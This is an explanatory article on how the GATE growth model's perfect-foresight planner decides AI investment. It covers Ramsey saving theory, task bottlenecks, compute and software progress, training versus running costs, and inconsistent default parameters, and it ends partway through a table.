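# Perfect-foresight investors in growth models of AI automation

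## Growth models in which an investor foresees automation

A growth model is a small set of equations that tracks how an economy's output changes from year to year, along with the labour and capital (machines, buildings, equipment) that produce it. In several recent growth models, spending on chips and research lets AI systems take over work that people now do, and the extra output pays for more chips and research. In some of these models, a single investor decides how much to spend and knows in advance how computing power will turn into automated work. Economists call this assumption perfect foresight, which means the decision-maker knows the whole future path of the economy and technology, given its own choices.

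The best-known model of this kind is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which the research organisation Epoch AI described in *GATE* (2025). Its investor spends far more on AI than anyone does in reality. Much of the reasoning behind that result is older than AI and starts with a question about saving.

### How much to save

An economy can consume what it produces or invest it. Investing leaves less to consume this year but adds capital, which raises output in later years. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He treated this as an optimisation problem of finding the feasible path of consumption that yields the most well-being over time. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, a rate he admitted was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". The rate is so high partly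 because Ramsey at first refused to count future enjoyment for less than present enjoyment, though he also worked out the case with discounting later in the paper.

A simpler kind of growth model does not require investors to look ahead. *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) assumes that society saves a constant fraction of its output every year. Capital grows quickly while it is scarce and more slowly later, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it. In the basic version, which leaves out technological progress, capital and output eventually grow only as fast as the workforce. Saving a larger fraction of output makes society richer but does not permanently raise its growth rate.

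In the 1960s David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans put Ramsey's forward-looking saver into an economy much like Solow's. Economists now call any growth model in which saving is chosen to maximise welfare over time a Ramsey model. Suppose everyone learns that machines will be able to do most jobs in fifteen years. If the saving rate is fixed, the news doesn't affect this year's investment. In a Ramsey model, investment can change at once because the news changes the value of saving.

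The saver in a Ramsey model is usually a representative household, an imagined household whose consumption and preferences stand for everyone's. Modellers often have an imagined social planner make the saving decision, allocating all of the economy's resources to maximise that household's welfare. GATE's investor is such a planner.

The household's preferences have two parameters. The rate of impatience, β, is the rate at which the household discounts future well-being. GATE's default is 5% a year, so well-being next year counts for about 95% as much as the same well-being now. Aversion to uneven consumption, η, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as the household gets richer. At GATE's default of 1.45, doubling the household's consumption reduces the benefit of one more dollar to a little over a third of what it was.

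Now let the household put off a dollar of consumption for a year and invest it at a real return of r. Next year it has 1 + r dollars, but each of them counts for less than a dollar does today. Impatience takes off β. If consumption per person is growing at a rate g, the household will also be richer by then, and that takes off roughly another η times g. When the return exactly makes up for both losses, the household has no reason to shift a dollar in either direction:

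r = β + ηg

With GATE's settings, the Ramsey rule implies that a household in an ordinary economy, where consumption grows at 3% a year, requires a return of 5% + 1.45 × 3% = 9.35%. If investments return more than that, the household does better to consume less now and invest more. As it does so, the best opportunities run out and the return on the next investment falls. Consumption also grows faster from its lower starting point, which raises the required return. Investment stops rising when the two returns are equal.

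*Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Dasgupta 2019) explains that the rule determines how fast consumption should grow but not the level from which it should start. Infinitely many paths satisfy the rule. On some of them the economy uses up its capital and collapses, and on others it accumulates capital that nobody ever gets to enjoy. To pick out the best path, the planner needs a further condition about the very long run. The right amount to invest this year therefore depends on everything that comes afterwards, which the planner must either know or assume.

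### Tasks, bottlenecks and labour that money can buy

Machines take over some kinds of work long before others, so Solow's model, which treats all labour as the same, is too coarse for studying automation. Models of automation therefore divide production into many tasks. People do all of them at first. Once AI becomes capable of a task, either people or machines can do it, and the model tracks the rising share of such tasks.

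How much automation raises output then depends heavily on how the tasks combine. GATE treats them as complements, so more of one task is worth little without more of the others. A building firm with software that draws up any number of house plans overnight will not finish many more houses with the same number of bricklayers. Economists call these Baumol effects, after William Baumol. When productivity grows much faster in some activities than in others, the slower ones become relatively scarce and expensive, and they hold back total output.

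*GATE* gives an example in which workers are spread evenly over all tasks and the tasks are moderately complementary. Unlimited labour for a third of the tasks then raises the combined output of all tasks by a factor of only 2.25. With GATE's default settings, which assume somewhat stronger complementarity, the factor is about 1.9. The human-only tasks are a bottleneck, which loosens as workers move into them from automated tasks and vanishes when no human-only tasks are left.

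Bottlenecks that cap the level of output can still allow fast growth as the economy approaches the cap. Output that rises 2.25-fold over four years is growing at about 22% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, a follow-up by two of GATE's builders, found that growth in the model may exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. They had expected Baumol effects to slow growth more. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it for taking bottlenecks seriously but doubted that one fixed number could represent them. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile because the way people and AI systems work together will probably change as the systems improve.

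Investors can pay for more AI labour, but they cannot buy a larger human population. People take decades to raise and train, and in GATE's default run their number grows by 0.25% a year whatever the planner does. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as their computing hardware allows, and investors can buy more hardware. GATE counts this labour in digital workers, where one digital worker is the amount of running AI that matches one human worker's output on a given task. More spending on chips, or on research that improves chips and algorithms, increases the number of digital workers.

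In Solow's model, growth slows because capital grows faster than labour. If AI can perform every task, the investor can expand labour and capital together, which removes this cause of the slowdown. Output can then keep growing at a rate set by how much the economy reinvests, until physical constraints or a scarce natural resource limits growth. According to Potlogea and Ho, the main lesson of the literature on AI and very fast growth is that growth accelerates across a range of standard models because AI labour is far easier to accumulate than human labour.

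Golub objects to the term "labor accumulation" in *GATE* because the things that accumulate are algorithms and specialised hardware. Starting up an AI system for an afternoon and then shutting it down does not add to a stock of workers. *GATE* itself describes the term as a metaphor, chosen partly because it is simpler to analyse, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Golub's version is still more useful for thinking about an investor, because it identifies what the money buys.

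### From climate models to GATE

GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type of model that links a physical or technical process to the economy and lets each affect the other. The precedent from climate economics is William Nordhaus's DICE model, in which production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming damages production. A planner in DICE solves a Ramsey problem that includes the climate, weighing the cost of cutting emissions now against the harm avoided later.

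Epoch AI's GATE model keeps the structure of a climate-economy model but replaces the climate with computing. Epoch AI describes its core as a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and higher output allows more investment. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) combines the two subjects by adding AI to a climate model, under the name DICE-AI. It calculates the share of output that the economy should invest in AI, which first falls and later rises.

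Climate economists have long argued about the household's preferences, and their argument shows that small differences in impatience can produce large differences in the saving a Ramsey model recommends. Dasgupta takes a simple economy, in which capital earns a return r of 5% a year forever, and applies the values of β and η from three well-known climate studies. The best saving rate, as a share of output, is (r − β) / (ηr). This is 40% with Nordhaus's values, 67% with William Cline's, and 98% with Nicholas Stern's, which set impatience close to zero. Dasgupta calls the 98% figure outlandish.

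GATE's investor is fairly impatient by the standards of climate economics, so its heavy spending must result mostly from the return that the model assumes on AI investment. With GATE's default preferences and a 5% return, the best saving rate in Dasgupta's economy is zero, because the return only just compensates for impatience. With a 20% return, the best rate rises to about 52%.

Epoch AI released GATE on 21 March 2025, along with an interactive version that lets anyone change the assumptions and see how the results change. Epoch AI credits Ege Erdil with starting the project, building the early prototype and contributing central ideas, while Tamay Besiroglu coordinated the work. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economic side, and Anson Ho helped choose the parameter values. They intended GATE partly to encourage discussion between economists and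 AI researchers, by giving economists a detailed account of how computing power drives AI progress and AI researchers a detailed account of investment, adjustment costs and bottlenecks.

Epoch AI's *GATE* announcement (2025) advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative picture of how automation might unfold, not as precise predictions. The documentation likewise calls them conditional forecasts, which show what follows if the assumptions hold, not what Epoch AI expects to happen. This is reasonable for a first model, but it doesn't establish which assumptions are responsible when a result looks wrong.

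Other models of AI progress have no optimising investor. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, for example, the share of resources going to AI rises at rates the modeller sets beforehand. A modeller could also tie spending to AI firms' current revenue. Either approach lets the modeller start spending at today's level and have it grow at a believable pace. In GATE, the optimisation determines spending, so it may start far from today's level or grow at an implausible pace.

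GATE's simulated investment in AI is far from actual spending. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's investor would put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, the first year of the simulation. That is roughly a quarter of world output. The five largest operators of cloud data centres spent about $380 billion that year on long-lived assets of every kind, according to Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #13*.

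## What perfect foresight means and what is assumed along with it

An investor has perfect foresight if it predicts with certainty, and correctly, every future quantity that matters to its decision. An investor that is certain but mistaken does not have perfect foresight, and neither does one that knows only the correct probabilities.

In GATE, the date by which machines will be able to do half of all work depends on how much the planner spends. The planner knows what that date would be under each plan it could adopt, so it can compare the plans before choosing one.

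Economists also use the assumption for more ordinary questions. Dynare's *Deterministic simulations*, a guide to a program for solving economic models, describes the usual exercise, in which people learn of a current or future change and the simulation tracks how they react in anticipation and afterwards. GATE's default run resembles an extreme version of this. Its planner starts with the factories and chips of 2025, which people built without knowing the future, and knows from the first day how automation will proceed.

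### Certainty, patience, control and reward

Economists often make a weaker assumption called rational expectations, under which people use their information without making systematic mistakes. Suppose a data centre costs $60 million to build. It will be worth $200 million if AI keeps improving and nothing if progress stalls, and the investor knows the odds are even. Building it is a good bet, with an average profit of $40 million, but half the time the data centre ends up worthless. An investor with perfect foresight would build only when AI was going to keep improving, and would make an average profit of $70 million per decision, including decisions not to build. If nothing in a model is random, the two assumptions are equivalent.

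The example also shows that foresight does not always raise investment, since half the time the investor who knows the future builds nothing. GATE's planner, by contrast, foresees a future that favors investment. Epoch AI explains that, by default, investors in the model are certain about the path of automation, including that every task will eventually be automated.

Foresight is also different from patience. If a chip factory is sure to turn each dollar into ten after fifteen years, it returns about 16.6% a year. An investor who requires 20% a year can know this and still refuse to invest, while a university endowment that would accept 5% may have no idea what the factory will be worth.

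Perfect foresight does not guarantee coordination either. Suppose a data centre would be profitable if another company built a power station beside it, and the power station would be profitable if the data centre were built. Each company correctly foresees that the other will not build, so neither does. Both have perfect foresight, but nobody can make the two decisions together. A government ministry that controlled both projects could coordinate them, but it might still have to guess whether anyone would want the computing power.

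Finally, an investor may foresee a benefit that it cannot collect. A chip designer might know for certain that a $20 billion research project would be worth $100 billion to the world. It would still turn the project down if rivals would copy the design so quickly that it earned only $5 billion. Another company that could keep its designs secret might collect the full value of its research without knowing beforehand which projects would succeed.

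GATE's default planner has perfect foresight, controls the whole world economy and counts every benefit of its spending, whoever receives it. It is not unusually patient. Epoch AI offers optional features that make the planner less certain about automation and less responsive to the benefits of research, but none that replaces the planner with competing firms.

### What the planner maximises and what it controls

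The planner ranks plans by the representative household's total well-being over time:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−(β − n)t) × [c(t)^(1 − η) − 1] / (1 − η) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t, β is the household's impatience, and η is its aversion to uneven consumption. The population growth rate, n, appears because a larger population means more people enjoy each future year's consumption. With the default values, the weight on a future year falls by 5% − 0.25% = 4.75% a year, so well-being fifteen years from now counts about half as much as well-being this year.

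The fraction in the formula converts consumption into a well-being score, which has a ceiling at GATE's default η of 1.45. If today's consumption is set to 1, today's score is zero. Doubling consumption raises the score to about 0.6 and a tenfold increase raises it to about 1.4, but no amount of consumption can raise it above 2.2. A tenfold increase therefore delivers almost two-thirds of the possible improvement. Reaching a moderately rich future sooner matters much more than eventually reaching an astronomically rich one, so the prospect of astronomical wealth can't explain the planner's heavy spending.

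Only consumption enters the formula. *GATE* acknowledges that the model leaves out the choice between consumption and leisure, for example. Because one household represents everyone, the planner also ignores how consumption is distributed.

Each year the planner divides the world's output among five uses:

L·c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

Y is output and L·c is total consumption, where L is the number of people, which GATE takes from the labour force. The other terms are investment in computing hardware (I_Q), hardware research (I_H), software research (I_S) and all other capital (I_K), such as factories and machines. World output is $110 trillion at the start of the default run. The world has nobody to borrow from, so each dollar spent on AI leaves a dollar less for consumption or other investment that year. No investment can be negative, so a planner that builds too many chips can stop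 replacing them as they wear out but cannot convert them back into consumption.

The planner also divides the available effective compute (computing work adjusted for improvements in algorithms) between training AI systems, which widens the range of tasks they can do, and running existing ones, which supplies more digital workers. It assigns human workers to tasks as well.

### What the planner knows

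Most importantly, the planner knows how much computation it takes to automate any given share of the economy's tasks. GATE measures this computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start and all of them once training reaches 10^36.5 effective FLOP, after an adjustment for the extra ability that systems gain from running longer. These defaults imply that the share begins to rise at around 10^30.6 FLOP and gains roughly 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in FLOP. The planner therefore knows that automating half of all tasks will take about 10^33.2 FLOP.

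The planner knows the rest of the model's equations just as precisely, including how research spending improves chips and algorithms, how much more it costs to expand quickly, how fast hardware wears out, and how much output a given mix of people, machines and AI will produce. *GATE* treats most of its settings as uncertain and gives a range of values for them, but the planner in any one run takes a single value as fact.

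| What the planner knows | Default value | Range in *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Share of tasks AI can do at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Computing needed to replace one worker on the easiest task | 10^15 FLOP a year | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Best chip efficiency that is physically possible | 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar | 10^21 to 10^25 |
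| Annual population growth | 0.25% | −1% to 2% |

The range for full automation spans a factor of 100 million. Its default value comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. No real investor could know the true value, and one who believed the top of the range would have much less reason to hurry than one who believed the bottom.

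The planner's perfect foresight also covers only what is in the model. *GATE* lists several things the model leaves out, including shortages of training data and laws that might keep AI out of certain occupations, such as judging. The planner invests without taking these obstacles into account, which could explain some of the gap between its spending and actual spending.

### How the program finds the best plan

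The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Epoch AI's program searches for the best plan numerically. It divides time into years, and in each year the planner sets five shares for the uses of output and two for the uses of computing power. Each group of shares must add up to 100%, which leaves five free choices a year.

Formulas supply the remaining decisions, so the program does not have to search for them. If people can change jobs freely, for instance, the best arrangement spreads them evenly over the tasks that AI cannot do. Once the planner has decided how much computing power to use for running AI, another formula divides it among the automated tasks.

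The search covers 160 years, so a complete plan consists of 800 numbers. The program starts with a guess at all 800, simulates the economy from the first year to the last, and adds up the household's discounted well-being. It then calculates how the total would change if each number were slightly higher or lower, and adjusts the whole plan in the direction that raises well-being. It repeats these steps until further adjustments make almost no difference or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. This method is usually called gradient descent, although here the program is maximizing a quantity rather than minimizing one.

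The program optimizes over 160 years but reports only the first 80. A planner whose world ends in year 160 has no reason to leave capital behind, so it stops investing and consumes more as the end approaches. Reporting only the first half keeps most of this distortion out of the results. Well-being in year 160 gets about one two-thousandth of the weight of well-being at the start, and *GATE* found that extending the horizon further made a negligible difference. The long horizon also stands in for the condition about the very long run that every Ramsey model needs.

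Perfect foresight makes this search much easier. Nothing surprises the planner, so it can choose a plan for all 160 years at the outset and never revise it. A planner unsure how far automation could go would need a separate plan for each thing it might learn. GATE implements perfect foresight by using the same equations to choose the plan and to calculate its outcome.

A program that improves its plan only in small steps can stop at one that no small change can improve, even though a very different plan would be better. The appendix to *GATE* has an unfinished drafting note where it might have explained how the solver avoids this.

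Epoch AI built in two checks on whether the program has found the best plan. In the first, the program solves the problem again using much simpler plans, such as a single set of choices for the whole period before automation begins. If a simple plan produces more well-being than the plan from the full search, the full search missed a better plan. The second check is for very high consumption, where the well-being formula becomes so flat that the program has trouble finding which changes raise well-being. The program replaces that part of the formula with a steeper one, searches again, and scores the new plan with the original formula. If the new plan scores higher than the first one, the first search fell short.

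Passing both checks does not prove that the program has found the best plan. Epoch AI warns that some predictions may result from optimisation errors, and advises anyone who gets a counterintuitive result to see whether it changes a lot when the settings change slightly. The $25 trillion figure is surprising enough to warrant this test.

### When a market would choose the same path

No planner runs the world economy, but under certain conditions a competitive market produces the same result as a planner would. This is the usual justification for comparing a planner's spending with that of actual companies.

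The Johns Hopkins University lecture notes *Decentralizing the Ramsey/Cass-Koopmans Model* work through the argument for an ordinary Ramsey model. Many identical households own the economy's capital and rent it to many small firms. Each household knows all future wages and interest rates but is too small to affect them. Firms rent capital until one more unit would add only as much to output as it costs to rent. A household's return on savings is therefore the output from an extra unit of capital, minus wear and tear, which is the same return a planner would consider. The planner also has the same preferences as the households, so both choose the same path of consumption and investment.

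In the market version, a perfect foresight equilibrium is one in which households make their expectations come true by acting on them. If everyone expects high interest rates and saves more as a result, capital becomes plentiful and interest rates fall, so the expectation was wrong. QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Competitive Equilibrium*, a lecture on the same model, also finds that a market where consumers and firms take prices as given produces the planner's allocation.

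The planner's solution no longer matches the market's if one person's decision affects others in ways that prices do not reflect, or if households face individual risks that they cannot insure against. In his review of GATE, Golub points out that with sufficiently complete markets the two solutions would be the same, except for the effects of research on people who do not pay for it. He adds that even this exception could disappear in some version of the model if markets for intellectual property paid researchers for everything they contribute.

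Companies in existing markets capture far less of the benefit of their innovations than the model's planner counts. Suppose a laboratory that owns 5% of the world's computing power discovers an algorithm that makes all AI systems 10% more efficient. The planner counts the gain on every chip in the world. If the laboratory keeps the algorithm secret, it gains only on its own 5%. If the idea leaks, it may lose even that advantage as rivals cut their prices. Licensing could recover some of the difference, but it is hard to charge for an idea that others can copy or rediscover. *GATE* acknowledges that counting all these spillovers may bias the model's path for the economy substantially upwards.

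Training raises a similar problem, although Epoch AI's optional feature for research spillovers does not cover it. The planner pays to train one leading system and runs copies of it everywhere. Competing laboratories would each have to train their own, and if competition pushed the price of AI labour down to the cost of running it, none of them would recover their training costs. Laboratories therefore need some secrecy or market power to fund training, so the market departs from the perfectly competitive case, in which the planner's choices are a good guide to market outcomes.

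Not all of these differences make the planner spend more than a market would. Golub notes that firms may overinvest when the winner takes nearly the whole market, because each hopes to secure the monopoly profits. He also doubts that companies do too little AI research from society's point of view, because they ignore the harm it might cause, such as loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. GATE's planner ignores these harms too, because its well-being formula omits them. Golub considers the planner a reasonable starting point but wanted Epoch AI to study how taxes, subsidies and other departures from the planner's choices would change the results. That seems right, because a market might spend more than the planner does, and the planner's spending doesn't fully reflect what would be best for society.

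The word "investor" obscures some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's documentation uses it when discussing what the decision-maker believes, but refers elsewhere to a social planner. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, Benzell and Fradkin describe a representative agent that makes all the big saving and investment decisions. QuantEcon's *Cass-Koopmans Model* calls the decision-maker in a planned economy a "dictator". Such a planner faces no prices and has no budget of its own, and it can order everyone to consume less.

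An actual investor has to raise money from savers and then earn it back by selling something. If competition makes AI labour very cheap, most of the benefit may go to customers, which is fine for the planner because the same household receives all of it. A fund manager could therefore share the planner's forecast for the whole economy and still expect to lose money on the same spending.

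## How spending becomes automated work in GATE

Suppose the planner moves one more dollar from consumption to AI at the start of 2025. That dollar can buy chips, or fund research into better chips or better algorithms. Each option adds to the world's effective compute, which the planner uses to train AI systems and run them as digital workers.

### Buying chips and improving them

At GATE's starting efficiency, a dollar of hardware performs about 10^18 FLOP a year. This figure is based on Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. *GATE* prices the chip at $30,000 in one passage and $40,000 in another, but the result rounds to 10^18 with either price. A planner that expands quickly gets less computation per dollar, because GATE makes fast expansion steeply more expensive.

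The world's stock of computing hardware, Q, is the number of FLOP it can perform in a year. It changes according to

dQ/dt = i × H − 0.3 × Q

Here H is hardware efficiency, in FLOP a year per dollar, and i is the spending on chips that remains after the extra cost of expanding quickly. The last term covers chips that fail or become obsolete. At 30% a year, half of the computing power bought at any time is gone after about 2.3 years. Epoch AI took this rate from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. GATE also limits the usable stock to 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because computers give off heat and the Earth can shed only so much of it. The starting stock is about twenty billion times smaller than this limit, so the limit has no effect for a long time.

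Research on chips raises H. Research on algorithms raises software efficiency, S, which is the number of effective FLOP that one physical FLOP is worth. S equals 1 in 2025 by definition. The two laws of motion have the same form:

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H) × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S) × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

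I_H and I_S are annual research spending on hardware and software, which start at $100 billion and $5 billion respectively. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when spending rises. It is 0.14 in both equations, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The exponent φ sets how much harder further progress becomes as the technology improves. Epoch AI chose the constants θ so that efficiency starts out growing at recent rates, 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software.

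The fraction at the end of each equation starts at 1 and falls to zero as efficiency nears its ceiling. By default, chips can become up to 100,000 times more efficient than in 2025, and algorithms up to 10,000 times. The fraction halves the speed of hardware progress once chips are about 300 times more efficient.

Epoch AI's paper and online documentation for the model are inconsistent about φ. The paper sets it at 0.32 for software, so research spending must rise almost fivefold each time software efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same rate. The documentation lists the ratio λ/φ as 1.25, which requires a rise of only about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI seems to have calculated the paper's φ from an early value of λ, 0.4, and then reduced λ to 0.14 without recalculating φ. The discrepancy matters because Epoch AI counts the returns to research among the settings that most affect the results.

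### Why software helps old chips

Owners can run a better algorithm on the chips they already have, but a better chip design does nothing for chips already in a data centre. Effective compute, C, is Q × S as long as the heat limit is far away, so it changes according to

dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) + i × H × S − 0.3 × C

Software progress raises the effective compute of the whole stock of chips, while hardware progress improves only new purchases. If the stock stays the same size and its owners replace 30% of their chips every year, a 10% better algorithm raises effective compute by 10% at once, but 10% better chips raise it by 3% in the first year. The difference is smaller when the stock is growing fast. If it triples in a year, more than three-quarters of the chips are new, and nearly all of those benefit from recent designs.

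Golub thought this distinction critical and knew of no earlier economic model that made it. Recent data are compatible with GATE's starting rate for software. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from something other than extra computing capacity. If it came mostly from better software, it is close to the 1.7 that GATE assumes for 2025.

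### Training AI and running it

The cost of training an AI system doesn't depend on how many copies the planner runs, but each copy adds a running cost. GATE treats training as one run that never ends, so the run's size, C_T, grows each year by the effective compute the planner adds. Real laboratories start new runs, but training budgets have grown so quickly that the latest additions make up most of the total anyway.

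Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives an example of the choice between training a system and running it. A developer has used 10^26 FLOP to train a system and uses another 10^26 to run it. With 10^26 more, the developer could double the output by running twice as many copies. It could also double the output by using the extra FLOP for training, because the better system would need less computing for each piece of work.

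Extra running can also make up for a lack of training. A system can reason for longer before answering, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. GATE expresses this as

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the factor by which the planner increases the computing used for a piece of work. The default value of m is 2, so a system with a tenth of the training can match a better-trained one by using a hundred times as much computing to run. GATE caps ι at 100,000. Extra running can therefore stretch a system's training by a factor of at most √100,000, or about 316.

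These settings come from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which examined several techniques for shifting computing between training a model and running it. Later evidence suggests that m = 2 is cautious. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that using ten times more computing to run a model improves it about as much as using three to ten times more to train it, which corresponds to an m between 1 and 2. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that a model with a tenth of the training had to generate about 14 times as much text to reach the same score on a test of hard science questions. That implies an m only slightly above 1, or less if the smaller model also used less computing per word.

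The exchange rate may also depend on the kind of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses charts in which a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run a model raised its score in a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and is rewarded for good answers, raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The article warns against relying on this comparison because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis.

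Golub wanted a clearer account of why GATE assumes that better-trained systems are cheaper to run, given that developers usually charge the most per word for their largest models. The assumption makes sense if a larger model solves a problem in fewer steps, but GATE does not specify how many fewer. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also reviewed the model, pointed out that it omits the computing laboratories use to run large numbers of research experiments, which he thought exceeded the amount used for either training or useful work.

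### How training opens up new tasks

GATE lines up all the tasks in the economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest, without saying which tasks are where. The share that AI can do depends only on capability, X, measured in effective FLOP:

- Below a threshold of 10^s, the share stays at its starting value of 10%.
- Between 10^s and 10^36.5, the share is 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ X − s) / (36.5 − s).
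- Above 10^36.5, the share is 100%.

The middle part is a straight line in the logarithm of capability. The starting value is 10% partly so that computing has some economic value in 2025. Epoch AI chose the figure to fit the share of world output that historically went to computing.

The figure for full automation comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI system. In the part of the analysis that Cotra trusted most, the system performs about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, roughly ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. The total depends on how much experience the system needs, which depends on how long it must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. This takes minutes at most for a customer service call, but might take years for some skills. Cotra's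 median ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP depending on this length of time. The estimate assumed 2020 algorithms, while GATE counts effective FLOP relative to 2025 algorithms. *GATE* describes no adjustment for the progress in between.

The threshold follows from a setting called the FLOP gap fraction. It is the part of the distance between the largest existing training run and full automation, in factors of ten, over which automation takes place. The arithmetic from the paper's defaults is as follows:

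- The largest run at the start is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7.
- Full automation is 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 factors of ten away.
- The gap fraction is 0.55, so automation takes up the last 0.55 × 10.8 = 5.9 of them.
- The threshold is therefore 10^(36.5 − 5.9), or about 10^30.6.
- With maximum extra running, the starting system reaches 10^(25.7 + 2.5), or about 10^28.2.

The planner cannot automate any new tasks until capability has grown about 230-fold (roughly 10^2.4). GATE's starting compute stock can perform 10^28 effective FLOP a year, so if the planner used all of it for training, it would reach this threshold in about 14 months without buying more chips.

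Greenblatt wondered whether including the compute used to run AI made any difference to the model, and here it makes a large one. Without the boost from running AI with more compute, training compute would have to grow about 70,000-fold before it made a new task automatable, and the starting stock of compute would take more than 350 years to supply that much.

Full automation is much further off. It requires about 10^34 effective FLOP of training, assuming the maximum extra compute is used to run the AI. At 2025 efficiency, the hardware to do that training in one year would cost $10,000 trillion, about 90 years of world output. If research first made chips 300 times better and algorithms 100 times better, the cost would fall to about $300 billion, excluding any extra cost of expanding quickly. The planner therefore needs to invest in both research and chips, and each makes the other more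 valuable.

Training runs may also face a physical limit that the model leaves out. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 physical FLOP. Even with algorithms at their ceiling, full automation would take about 10^30 physical FLOP, which is within that range.

### Defaults that disagree

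The appendix to *GATE* lists the default settings in tables and explains them in notes underneath. For five settings, the two give different values.

| Setting | Value in the table | Value in the note |
|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105 trillion |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Highest possible software efficiency | 10^4 | 10^5 |
| Software research spending at the start | $5 billion | $10 billion |
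| Effect of software research spending (λ_S) | 0.0625 | 0.14 |

Epoch AI's online documentation agrees with the table on the first four and with the note on λ_S. The default of 0.0625 looks like a slip, because it lies outside the table's allowed range of 0.14 to 1.

The gap fraction matters most for the early years. At 0.52, the threshold rises to about 10^30.9, and capability must grow about 480-fold to reach it. The gap is also defined inconsistently. The formula in the appendix measures it from the point where AI can do 20% of tasks, while the automation function measures it from the point where the share starts to rise above 10%. If the formula is right, the threshold falls to about 10^29.8, and capability needs to grow only 40-fold.

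### What a digital worker costs

Once AI can do a task, the number of digital workers on it is the computing power that the planner assigns to the task divided by the computing power that one digital worker needs. If i is the task's place in the line, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, one digital worker needs

10^(15 + 9i) × max(1, training required for the task / C_T)^2 FLOP a year

The first part, the minimum, is 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task, a figure Epoch AI based on early software for reading printed characters. For the hardest task it is 10^24 FLOP a year, roughly 30 times the estimate Epoch AI cites for the human brain's yearly computation.

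The second part is a penalty for using a system with too little training. If a task needs ten times more training than the system has had, each digital worker needs a hundred times the minimum compute. When AI can only just do a task, the penalty is a factor of 100,000. Dividing these compute requirements by 10^18 FLOP per dollar gives the cost of the hardware behind one digital worker at 2025 efficiency.

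| Place in the line of tasks | When AI can only just do the task | Once training has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6,300 | $0.06 |
| 30% | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| 50% | $3.2 million | $32 |
| 100% | $100 billion | $1 million |

Chips and algorithms would have improved a great deal before AI reached the lower rows, so the actual costs would be far smaller. The pattern within each row would still be the same. AI becomes able to do a task while its labour is still expensive, and further training then makes that labour almost free. This gives the planner a reason to keep training AI after it can do the task.

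These costs include only computing hardware. The *GATE* announcement says that AI systems would need robots or other equipment to replace people in many jobs, and that the model does not account for this.

Greenblatt objected from the other direction, because more computing in GATE provides more digital workers but never better ones. As far as he could tell, this ignores superhuman speed and quality, which might let AI speed up research or build chip factories in new ways. In GATE, research progress depends only on how much money is spent on it. *GATE* argues that a budget can represent AI researchers as well as human ones, and that users can change λ if they think research will become more productive. A user could represent part of Greenblatt's view that way, but λ would stay the same throughout a run, however capable the AI became.

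### From tasks to world output

GATE combines the human and digital workers on all tasks into a single quantity, effective labour, E:

E = (∫₀¹ (workers on task i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

World output then depends on effective labour and on the stock of ordinary capital, K:

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

A stands for all other technology, which GATE holds constant. An optional term for land and natural resources is off by default.

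The negative exponent ρ creates the bottleneck. When the number of workers on a task is very large, that number raised to the power −0.65 is close to zero, so the task adds almost nothing to the sum. The sum then depends almost entirely on the tasks that still need people. Epoch AI based ρ on estimates of substitution in the economy as a whole, not on measurements of how tasks combine.

Now suppose an economy starts with no automation, workers spread evenly across tasks, and effective labour (E) equal to 1, and then 30% of tasks become almost free. Again by arithmetic from the paper's defaults, E rises to 0.7^(−1/0.65) = 1.73 if the workers on the automated tasks stay where they are. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many workers, and E rises to 1.73 × 1.43 = 2.47.

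| | Effective labour | Output with existing capital | Output after capital has grown in step |
|---|---|---|---|
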